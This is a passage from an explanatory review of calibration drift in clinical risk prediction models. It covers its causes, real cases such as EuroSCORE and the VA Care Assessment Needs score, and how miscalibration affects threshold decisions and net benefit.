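| The 15% group, formerly half at 5% risk and half at 25%, is now 80% at 25% | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Label shift, a treatment that helps everyone and new equipment all produce a negative intercept, a slope of 1 and an unchanged AUC, and missed codes produce nearly the same pattern. These three measures therefore cannot identify the cause, but the average prediction helps. From a starting value of 20%, it falls to 18.6% under label shift and stays the same after the treatment, because the inputs do not change. With the new equipment it rises to 27.6%, although the event rate stays at 20%.

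*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects many real cases from studies that tried to explain why a medical model was miscalibrated. The investigators mostly offered plausible explanations after finding the problem, and rarely tested them.

### Treatment and prevalence

A treatment that mainly helps high-risk patients lowers the intercept and brings the true risks closer together, which also lowers the slope and the AUC. This can happen when staff use the model's predictions to decide whom to treat.

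In one case, a model of chronic cardiometabolic disease built on data from 1989 to 2005 overpredicted in an Australian study that ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. But the Australian study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, and either difference could have caused the overprediction.

A change in prevalence fully explains miscalibration in a diagnostic model under label shift, but not in a prognostic model. Fewer patients may die because they arrive healthier, treatment has improved, or the hospital counts deaths differently. If the inputs fully capture the patients' better health, the predictions fall with the death rate and the model stays calibrated, and the intercept moves only when the inputs miss a change.

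*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) simulated rising and falling event rates. The intercept of a model that nobody updated moved further from 0 at each check, but its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. The average C-index, a version of the AUC for survival data, was 0.81 in the final period whether or not the model had been updated.

### Outcome definitions and coding

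A broader definition of the outcome, or a more thorough search for it, produces more positives, so a model built on the old outcome underpredicts. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer model from a time when doctors took six tissue samples per biopsy. Doctors later took twelve, and pathologists changed how they graded tumours, so more patients were diagnosed with high-grade disease and the model underestimated risk.

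The effect on the AUC depends on which cases gain or lose the label. If coders miss positives at random, the ones they record are still a representative sample of all positives, so the AUC barely falls. If they label negatives as positive at random, low-scoring cases enter the positive class and the AUC falls more. In the table, mislabeling 5% of negatives lowers the AUC more than missing 30% of positives, because there are four times as many negatives.

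Changing who makes the judgment can easily introduce label errors of this kind. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52. They also cite a review of 27 studies of delirium, in which the recorded incidence varied widely because staff used many different methods and checked patients once a day in some studies and more often in others.

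### Measurement and missing inputs

Random error in an input damages both calibration and ranking. In simulations from *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a model with a single input had an average AUC of 0.745 where it was developed. When a new setting measured the input less precisely, the AUC dropped to 0.655 and the median calibration slope to 0.38, because the model's predictions varied with the noise as if it were signal.

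Better measurement also breaks calibration. When the model was developed on imprecise measurements and then received precise ones, its AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but its median calibration slope was 3.1. The model had learned to give a noisy input little weight, so its predictions were far too close to the average risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see an improvement. The effects were smaller in models with a second input that was measured the same way in both settings.

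Jenkins and colleagues cite nine real-world examples in which a changed measurement procedure caused miscalibration. The change can be as small as a difference in what doctors write down. Researchers ask every patient in a study about a family history of prostate cancer, but doctors tend to record it only if a close relative had an aggressive case. Swaminathan and colleagues note that a recorded family history is therefore associated with a larger increase in risk in clinical data than in research data.

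The Polish registry may contain a similar change, although its written definitions stayed the same. The share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, and the diagnosis's crude association with death changed from lower odds to higher. Liberski and colleagues think it implausible that the effect of high blood pressure on the body reversed within a decade. They think the early diagnoses probably marked a select group of well-managed patients, and the later ones did not.

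A change of equipment can also damage the ranking if a model has learned to rely on which equipment was used. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Reassigning a hospital's scanners could therefore damage the model's ranking even if the patients stayed the same.

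The damage from missing or late inputs depends on what replaces them. If software treats a missing blood test as normal, sick patients receive low scores, which raises the intercept and lowers both the slope and the AUC. Filling in the average value usually pulls predictions toward the middle. The physician Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network, in a discussion of a risk model for US veterans, that the COVID-19 pandemic brought fewer lab tests, fewer hospital admissions and more telehealth. He suggested tracking the rate of missing lab results as an early sign of drift.

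### Selection of cases

If a hospital starts selecting patients differently based on variables the model uses, the result is covariate shift. A well-specified model stays calibrated under this shift, but its AUC changes with the spread of risks. Van Calster and colleagues report that the median AUC of 104 cardiovascular models fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics brought it back to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike. These patients came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrow range of people.

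Selecting patients by factors that a model doesn't use changes their baseline risk. CHARGE-AF, which predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation, was developed in the community and underpredicted that risk at an academic hospital that treats patients after a stroke. The selection was reversed for a model of indolent (slow-growing) prostate cancer. It was developed on patients who had gone to a doctor, usually for a specific reason, and it underpredicted indolent disease among men whose cancer was found by screening. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute both errors to how the patients reached the clinic.

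Selection can also be hard to distinguish from medical progress. In the Polish data, the odds ratio for death in cancer patients compared with everyone else fell from 0.96 to 0.46. This could reflect better cancer care or the growing share of patients from a regional cancer unit. The change was no longer significant once Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the treating unit.

### Misspecified models and new inputs

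A model's errors on some inputs can go unnoticed if they cancel out in the original mix of cases. Suppose cholesterol matters less for older people, but the model gives it the same weight at every age. The errors may cancel out in the development population but not in one with more older people. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that were developed on a younger group than the one they were tested on. The models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, so their calibration slope was too low, and correcting the intercept did not fix this. The researchers who tested the models attributed the problem to changes with age in how body mass index and cholesterol are associated with dementia.

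A flexible model, such as a random forest or a neural network, can learn these curves and interactions from the data. If that reduces its errors for each kind of patient, a change in the mix of patients will affect its calibration less. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine learning methods on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Among the models of death within 30 days, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression with an L2 penalty were less susceptible to calibration drift when the mix of patients changed.

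Flexibility cannot be the whole reason, because an L2 penalty doesn't let a regression fit new curves or interactions. The penalty shrinks large coefficients, which probably helps by making the predictions less extreme. Flexible models also aren't especially reliable outside the range of their training data. For example, a random forest gives a 95-year-old about the same prediction as otherwise similar patients at the oldest ages in its training data.

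A better fit to old data also doesn't help when the probability of the outcome given the inputs changes. All seven of Davis's methods kept their discrimination but lost calibration, and all overpredicted more as event rates declined.

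## Where has this been observed, and how large is it?

The measurements of calibration drift below all come from health care, specifically from hospitals, a hospital registry and the US health service for veterans. The mathematics of drift also applies to models that predict ad clicks or loan defaults, but the sizes and speeds reported here do not carry over, because they depend on how medical practice and record keeping change. None of the studies drew a random sample of deployed models, so they can't be used to estimate how many models drift.

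### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Davis used the same seven methods to predict two outcomes in the veterans' hospitals. Davis trained the models of hospital-acquired kidney injury on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. For death within 30 days, the training admissions were from 2006 and the test admissions ran up to 2013. These tests were retrospective, so the models could not have influenced anyone's treatment.

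According to Van Calster and colleagues' summary, the AUC of the kidney models stayed at roughly 0.75 for nine years. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have overpredicted cases by 24% by the end, an error of about 0.23 on the log-odds scale. The actual overprediction may have been larger, because later patients were older and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would usually raise a model's predictions.

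Random forests and neural networks drifted less than most regressions in the kidney models, as they had in the mortality models. The differences among the kidney models grew while the associations between inputs and outcome were changing. Davis concludes that regression models need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models.

EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

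Deaths fell by about a third over the decade, while the model's predictions rose by about a third. By the end, the average patient was older, and more patients had recently had a heart attack. The researchers suggested that surgeons may have become more willing to operate because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. If so, the same improvements that lowered the death rate also led surgeons to operate on patients with higher predicted risks.

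Part of the error was present at the start of the study, when EuroSCORE already overpredicted deaths by 37%. This may have been due to earlier drift or to differences between these hospitals and the ones where it was developed.

### A gap that opened within a year

EuroSCORE's error grew over a decade, but a similar error can appear from one year to the next. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The score is a logistic regression's estimate of a veteran's chance of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Its developers trained the model on records from 2016, and it went into use in January 2019.

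Kolla and colleagues used the original coefficients to recalculate the predictions for more than 5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, giving 27.8 million observations. The last column of the table shows the average prediction divided by the observed rate.

| Predictions made in December | Average prediction | Observed rate within 90 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 0.98 |
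| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 0.98 |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 1.25 |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 1.25 |

The model's average prediction stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate for the first three years. Then the observed rate fell by a fifth, but the average prediction did not change. In the last year, the model predicted about 40,000 more events than occurred among 5.5 million veterans. Kolla and colleagues report that its AUC remained stable.

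Other figures in the study also suggest that the ranking survived. The tenth of veterans with the highest scores accounted for 48% of all events in both the first year and the last. The share of this group who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which is almost exactly the fall expected if the group still accounts for 48% of events while the overall event rate drops from 3.76% to 2.97%. Kolla and colleagues count this fall among the signs of drift, but it reflects the lower event rate and does not imply that the model became worse at ranking veterans.

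The model was miscalibrated in the groups with the highest predicted risk. The same change in log-odds for all the veterans could explain this. If everyone's log-odds fall by 0.23, a risk of 18% becomes 15%, but a risk of 2% only becomes 1.6%, so the error is much easier to see among high-risk patients on a calibration plot.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the COVID-19 pandemic. That is plausible for the predictions made in December 2020, but less so for those made in December 2019. The 90 days covered by the 2019 predictions ended in March 2020, just as the pandemic was reaching American hospitals, and by then more than four-fifths of the total fall in the event rate had already happened. Kolla and colleagues mention other reasons a recorded event rate can change, including better data and new diagnostic criteria, but do not determine which applied here.

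Changes in the inputs do not seem to explain the drift either. The distributions of 19 inputs shifted markedly, and most of these inputs measured how often veterans used health care and had laboratory tests. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 records without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, the drift was no smaller.

### Intensive care in southern Poland

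Liberski and colleagues found a smaller drift in Polish intensive care units, and it depends more on how the registry recorded deaths. They split the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size. For each period after the first, they fitted a model to all the earlier periods and tested it on that one.

The AUCs in the four unseen periods were 0.76, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80. The calibration slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19, so the predictions were never meaningfully too extreme and were sometimes slightly too cautious. In the last period, the model predicted 44.4% mortality and the actual figure was 40.5%, so it predicted about 200 more deaths than occurred among 5,069 admissions.

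This design measures drift in a recently refitted model. The training data for the last test ran until November 2016, and the test patients arrived between then and January 2020. A model fitted only to the first patients, from 2010 and 2011, could have done better or worse. Mortality had varied only between 42.7% and 45.3% in the earlier periods before it fell to 40.5%, so those periods would have given little warning of the change.

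The size of the fall is uncertain because 756 records in the last period, or 15%, have a general outcome code whose meaning Liberski and colleagues could not confirm. They counted all of these patients as survivors. If about a quarter of them had died, the model's overprediction would disappear. That seems unlikely, because other fields in their records describe the patients as discharged with improvement and in good condition. But all the records came from two centers, so a local coding habit could have affected many of them at once.

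The hospitals in the registry also changed. Twenty-nine intensive care units contributed patients in the first period, but only 15 did in the last. One hospital, in Oława, supplied 301 admissions in the last period and none before. Some of the apparent drift over time may therefore reflect differences between hospitals.

These errors can be compared roughly on the log-odds scale, where the gap between average predicted and observed risk was 0.16 in the Polish data and 0.23 for the veterans' score, and grew from 0.33 to 1.05 for EuroSCORE. These gaps slightly understate the size of the calibration intercept, which was −0.20 in the Polish data, because individual predictions vary around the average. EuroSCORE's gap widened by an average of about 0.07 a year. A yearly rate describes that drift reasonably well, but it would describe the veterans' score badly because nearly all of that score's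 gap opened between two successive Decembers.

### Four systems in daily use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four systems that clinicians at one large healthcare organization were using. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of the study. Each cell in the table gives the results before deployment, in the first six months of use, and from the seventh month onward.

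| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

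In the first six months, systems A and B matched the pattern of the other studies. Their AUCs fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 and their intercepts became clearly negative. Their discrimination did not stay stable, and by the final phase A's AUC had fallen by 0.04 and B's by 0.05.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually deteriorated first. This may be partly because the calibration slope is more sensitive than the AUC. In the earlier example of a weakening relationship, a drop in the slope from 1 to 0.9 lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Both measures start to change at the same time, but the change in the AUC is easier to mistake for chance.

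System D did not follow the sequence. In the first six months its AUC fell by 0.03, three times as much as in any other system, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1. By the end, its discrimination had fallen the most of the four systems and its slope the least. A hospital that monitored only the slope would have concluded that D had deteriorated least.

Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with different definitions of early deployment. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its original value in the first three months, 0.11 below in the first six, and 0.14 below in the first nine. Treating these figures as running averages gives a shortfall of about 0.14 in months four to six and 0.20 in months seven to nine. The shortfall averaged 0.23 over the whole period after month six, so most of the decline seems to have come in the first year.

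### Weaker relationships or noisier inputs?

The event rates in these systems barely changed. In system A, for instance, the share of patients moved to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. A change in prevalence or better treatment therefore cannot explain most of the drift, unlike in EuroSCORE and the veterans' score.

The slopes and AUCs together give a clue about the cause. By the earlier formula, a weaker relationship between score and outcome lowers the AUC to about Φ(bσ/√2), where σ is the spread of the predicted log-odds and b is the new slope. Random error in the inputs lowers the slope in a different way:

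1. The error makes the predicted log-odds more spread out but tells the model nothing about the patients.
2. With normally distributed predictions, the new slope b is the old variance of the predicted log-odds divided by the new variance. The new spread is therefore σ/√b.
3. The AUC depends on the product of slope and spread, which is now √b × σ. The AUC is therefore about Φ(√b × σ/√2).

The square root of a 0.71 slope is 0.84, so noisy inputs reduce discrimination less than a weaker relationship that produces the same slope. For the measurement-error simulation described earlier, this formula gives an AUC of 0.66, and the simulated value was 0.655.

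The next table applies both formulas to Kopanitsa's systems, using each system's AUC before deployment and the change in its slope.

| System | Final AUC expected from a weaker relationship | Final AUC expected from noisy inputs | Final AUC observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Noisy inputs explain the results for systems A and B better than a weaker relationship between inputs and outcomes does. The numbers for system C are too close together to distinguish the two explanations. System D lost more discrimination than either explanation predicts, which suggests that something changed how its patients ranked by risk or made their predicted risks more alike.

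Random error can also produce a negative intercept. When positives are rare, an upward error in the log-odds adds more to a patient's probability than an equal downward error removes, so the average prediction rises. In systems with these AUCs and event rates, this would give intercepts of roughly −0.1 to −0.3, somewhat smaller than Kopanitsa reports. A combination of other changes could give the same numbers, so none of this proves that random error was the cause.

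The intercepts are hard to interpret because Kopanitsa's methods section does not state whether the slope was fixed at 1 when they were estimated. If it was, system A's final intercept of −0.36 means that its predictions were too high on average. If the intercept and slope came from the same regression, A's predictions were too high only above about 22%. Below that they were too low, so a patient given a 5% risk would have had an actual risk of about 8%. Only about 9% of A's patients had the outcome, so most predictions were probably below 22%, and the two readings imply opposite errors for the typical patient.

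### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa had direct evidence that the inputs were getting worse. More were missing at prediction time, and the data took longer to arrive. In systems A and B, the largest increases in missing data were in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms staff had not yet completed. Systems C and D had smaller increases, mainly in late laboratory results and measurements software had failed to extract from scans.

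Kopanitsa divided each system's history into intervals and regressed the calibration slope on several indicators to see which changes accompanied the loss of calibration. The coefficients are standardized, so System A's coefficient of −0.42 for missing inputs means that the calibration slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missingness was one standard deviation higher.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
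|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs had the strongest association in systems A, B and C. In D, which depends on measurements from scans, changes in which inputs were available had the strongest association. The confidence intervals for demographics included zero in every system. Kopanitsa also reports that changes in missing and late data tended to come before or with the loss of performance, and that the order held whichever system was left out of the analysis.

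The weak result for prevalence is little evidence about other models, because prevalence hardly changed here and the regression had little chance of detecting its effect. EuroSCORE and the veterans' score lost calibration while death or event rates fell substantially, so a similar regression on their records could have ranked the indicators quite differently.

Missing data increased and calibration slopes declined gradually over the same months, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Kopanitsa's pooled model includes a term for time, but this removes only the linear part of these trends. If the model used monthly data, as the study's main charts do, each system contributed only 18 to 24 points, and the published confidence intervals seem narrow for so few.

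All four systems belonged to one organization, and Kopanitsa kept them anonymous, so other researchers cannot examine the same models. The study also excluded any system that had been retrained or given a new threshold, whether to repair a failure or as a scheduled update, so the sizes in the tables apply to models that people left alone.

### Cases in which discrimination was also poor

Some models lose both discrimination and calibration when used in a new place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model that predicts death in the hospital from COVID-19, using data from 24 cohorts in 16 countries. On average, the AUC was 0.77, the calibration slope was 0.50, and 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted.

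Results varied widely between cohorts. For each measure, the study reports a range that should contain the result in 95% of new settings. The AUC range was 0.63 to 0.87, which covers both a weak model and a very good one. The range for deaths per 100 predicted was 23 to 189, so a new hospital could find that the model predicted more than four times the real number of deaths, or only about half. The slope range was 0.34 to 0.66, so a hospital adopting this model could expect its predictions to be too extreme. It could not know beforehand whether they would be too high or too low overall, or how well they would rank its patients.

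The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product widely used in American hospitals, had poor discrimination and poor calibration in routine care, according to outside evaluations cited by Kopanitsa. These evaluations compared the model's performance with its developers' expectations, so they do not show that it once worked well and then drifted.

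## When does the loss of calibration matter?

If a hospital phones the 100 patients with the highest risk scores each day, it needs only the order of the scores. It would call the same 100 patients even if every probability halved. If it instead phones every patient whose risk exceeds 20%, it needs accurate probabilities, because the same drift changes how many patients it calls.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend measures of ranking when there is a fixed quota, and measures that also depend on the probabilities when decisions are made case by case. They consider case-by-case decisions more common in practice. But they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that most evaluations relied on accuracy or the AUC.

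Even when a quota still selects the right patients, calling them can become less useful. In the veterans' data, the highest-scoring tenth still accounted for nearly half of all events at the end, but fewer people in that group had one. A quota can also select the wrong patients if drift affects only some of the cases on a shared list. Suppose two hospitals share the 100 calls and one installs equipment that adds 0.5 to every predicted log-odds for its patients. The ranking within each hospital is still correct, but patients at the hospital with the new equipment move ahead of equally ill patients at the other.

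Loss of calibration matters for prices and budgets because they are calculated directly from the probabilities. If a lender's model overpredicted defaults by as much as in the earlier example of falling prevalence, and each default cost $1,000, the lender would set aside $880,000 to cover $500,000 in losses. Mean calibration would be enough to correct the reserve, but pricing each loan by its own risk requires moderate calibration.

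Advice to one person also depends on the predicted probability itself. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilization, who may go through a stressful treatment with false hope if a model overstates their chance of a live birth. Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a heart attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 2% and might go without preventive treatment.

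### The threshold implied by the costs of errors

When the choice is between acting and not acting, the costs of the two possible errors determine the probability threshold for acting. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (acting on a negative case) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to act on a positive one).

1. Acting on a case with probability p costs (1−p) × C_FP on average.
2. Not acting costs p × C_FN on average.
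3. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1−p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 20%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule from the benefit of treating a sick person and the harm of treating a healthy one. In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost.

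The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so doctors can set it without measuring the harm of either error separately. For the ovarian cancer model ADNEX, a common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumor. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

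The rule works only if p is the true probability. After the fall in prevalence described earlier, the true odds of every case are 0.474 times the predicted odds. A prediction of 20% has odds of 0.25, so the true odds are 0.118 and the true probability is 10.6%. The true probability reaches 20% only at a prediction of 34.5%. Staff who follow the 20% rule therefore act needlessly on every case predicted between 20% and 34.5%, although the AUC is still 0.856. Of 10,000 cases, 683 fall in this range. About 98 of them are positive, too few to justify 585 false alarms when the rule accepts at most four per positive case.

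The two British cardiovascular models described earlier show a similar effect in real patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how much good a model's decisions do at a given threshold t. With n cases, it is

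net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1−t)

The factor t/(1−t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. It is 1/4 at a threshold of 20%, so four false positives cancel one true positive. A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. It also shows the net benefit of two policies that need no model: treating no one, which always scores 0, and treating everyone.

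The table gives the net benefit for the example after prevalence has fallen to 5%, expressed as true positives per 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | Drifted probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 247 | 273 |
| 10% | 148 | 188 |
| 20% | 58 | 106 |
| 50% | −8 | 25 |

At a threshold of 20%, drift has reduced the model's net benefit by 45%, but using the model is still better than treating no one. At 50%, it is worse than treating no one. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating no one only if the event rate among the cases it flags is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the cases it doesn't flag is below the threshold. In the example, the event rate among flagged cases is 24% at the 20% threshold, which is high enough to beat treating no one, but 48% at the 50% threshold,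 which is too low.

The same pattern appears in simulations by Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*. They distorted the probabilities of perfectly calibrated models without changing the ranking, using 500,000 simulated cases for each combination of AUC and event rate. Miscalibration lowered net benefit, but less so when the AUC was high or the threshold was near the event rate. Models did worse than deciding without a model when they overestimated risk at a threshold above the event rate or underestimated it at a threshold below. Predictions that were too extreme could cause both problems, but predictions that were not extreme enough never made a model worse than having none.

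Van Calster and Vickers studied a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery has no benefit. In 315 new patients, its AUC was 0.77 and its calibration slope was 0.53. Until the model was recalibrated, its net benefit was below that of a policy without a model at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%.

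Beating both of these policies is a low standard for a deployed model. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration is also harmful when a model beats both but would do substantially better after recalibration. The drifted model is such a case at a threshold of 20%.

### Stable net benefit at two German hospitals

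*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined whether drift affected decisions as well as probabilities. It used more than 180,000 hospital stays from each of two sites, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained separate models of acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis for each hospital, then tested the Nürtingen models on stays from 2018 to 2021 and the Bad Oeynhausen models on those from 2019 to 2021. Each pair of figures in the table gives the values for the first and last test years.

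| Hospital and condition | AUC | Incidence | Patients with an alert | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen, kidney injury | 0.905, 0.907 | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% | 20.0% |
| Nürtingen, delirium | 0.976, 0.962 | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Nürtingen, sepsis | 0.963, 0.956 | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Bad Oeynhausen, kidney injury | 0.908, 0.914 | 25.2%, 25.6% | 32.7%, 32.8% | 23.1% |
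| Bad Oeynhausen, delirium | 0.947, 0.936 | 3.3%, 2.9% | 20.6%, 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Bad Oeynhausen, sepsis | 0.974, 0.984 | 3.7%, 3.9% | 12.8%, 12.8% | 2.9% |

None of the AUCs differed significantly between years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. Even so, net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest.

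Whether miscalibration matters depends largely on where the errors fall relative to the decision threshold. In Nürtingen, the calibration curves left the diagonal at higher probabilities, while the alert thresholds for delirium and sepsis were below 3%. If a patient's predicted risk is 60% and the true risk is 40%, the alert appears either way, and net benefit doesn't change because only errors that move a case across the threshold affect it.

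The low thresholds also give each false alarm little weight in net benefit. At a threshold of 2.7%, about 36 false alerts cancel one true positive. The Nürtingen sepsis model gave alerts for 5.3 more patients per 100 in 2021 than in 2018, although sepsis was no more common and the share of cases missed was stable, so nearly all the extra alerts were probably false. They reduced net benefit by about as much as missing 0.15 cases of sepsis per 100 patients, or 9% of all cases. A nurse would notice 45% more alerts, but a statistical test could easily fail to detect the change in net benefit.

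The researchers chose these thresholds to balance the rate of false alarms against the rate of missed cases, not because anyone had decided that catching one case of sepsis was worth 36 false alerts. If staff considered ten false alerts as bad as one missed case, the threshold would be 9%, and miscalibration at higher probabilities might change more decisions. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold doesn't reflect real harms and benefits.

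Finding no significant differences is also weak evidence that net benefit stayed the same. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration that would spare 9 of every 100 men a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 men, its net benefit would not differ significantly from that of performing a biopsy on everyone at a 10% threshold. At a 5% threshold, a test would have little power even with 250,000 men. The German comparison was between years rather than policies, so these sample sizes don't apply to it directly, but low power is still a problem.

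The researchers also equalized incidence across years before comparing the decision curves. This keeps a change in incidence from looking like a change in the model, but it also excludes one of the main causes of calibration drift. The study was retrospective, and the researchers didn't know when each illness began, so some alerts may have come after the onset of delirium or sepsis, too late to help prevent it.

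### Should one score combine calibration, prevalence and costs?

Flores and colleagues argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the usual measures each leave out something a clinic needs. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary test as equally bad, and it measures performance only at the prevalence in the test data. The AUC ignores calibration. It can be read as an average over different prevalences, but the model's own scores determine the weight of each one. Reporting a calibration error alongside the AUC doesn't solve the problem, because the two have different units and a reader can't tell whether a gain of 0.02 in AUC makes up for a given loss of calibration.

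One proposal is to fix the ratio of error costs, choose the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and average net benefit over that range. The average weights the log-odds of prevalence uniformly, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has its midpoint near 1 in 1,000. The result is in units of true positives, which puts losses from poor calibration and poor discrimination on the same scale.

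The method also shows where a model needs to be calibrated. For one decision at a known prevalence, the true risk at each score only needs to be on the same side of the threshold as the score. If prevalence may vary, the model needs to be calibrated over a band of scores. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 20% and a prevalence between 5% and 10%, that band runs from 20% to 34.5% on the original scale.

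This score assumes label shift and a user who knows the new prevalence and corrects the probabilities for it. It therefore measures how well a model could perform across clinics, but does not measure the harm in a hospital that has not noticed the change. Flores, Schiff and colleagues instead hold prevalence fixed and average the harm from wrong decisions over a range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, for cases in which the relative harm of false positives and false negatives is unknown.

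Van Calster and colleagues also want evaluations to include error costs, but they recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot and net benefit separately. A combined score could fall because of miscalibration, which recalibration may fix, or lost discrimination, which usually requires better inputs or a new model. Separate measures make it easier to tell which happened, so they are more useful for monitoring a deployed model, while a combined score is better suited to choosing between models.

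### How much miscalibration is tolerable?

A small calibration error changes few decisions, and the ones it changes are close calls. Acting on a case whose true probability p is below the threshold t, rather than leaving it alone, raises the expected loss by (t−p) × (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. If the threshold is 20% and a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, acting on a case with a true risk of 19% adds a loss equal to 0.05 false positives, compared with 0.47 for a case with a true risk of 10.6%.

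The total loss therefore grows much faster than the error. In the example with a 5% prevalence, overpredicting every log-odds by 0.75 lost 48 true positives per 10,000 cases at a threshold of 20%. Half that error would lose about 10. If each score's gap applied equally to everyone, the veterans' score's gap of 0.23 in log-odds would lead to wrong decisions only for predictions between 20% and 24%, while EuroSCORE's final gap of 1.05 would do so for predictions between 20% and 42%.

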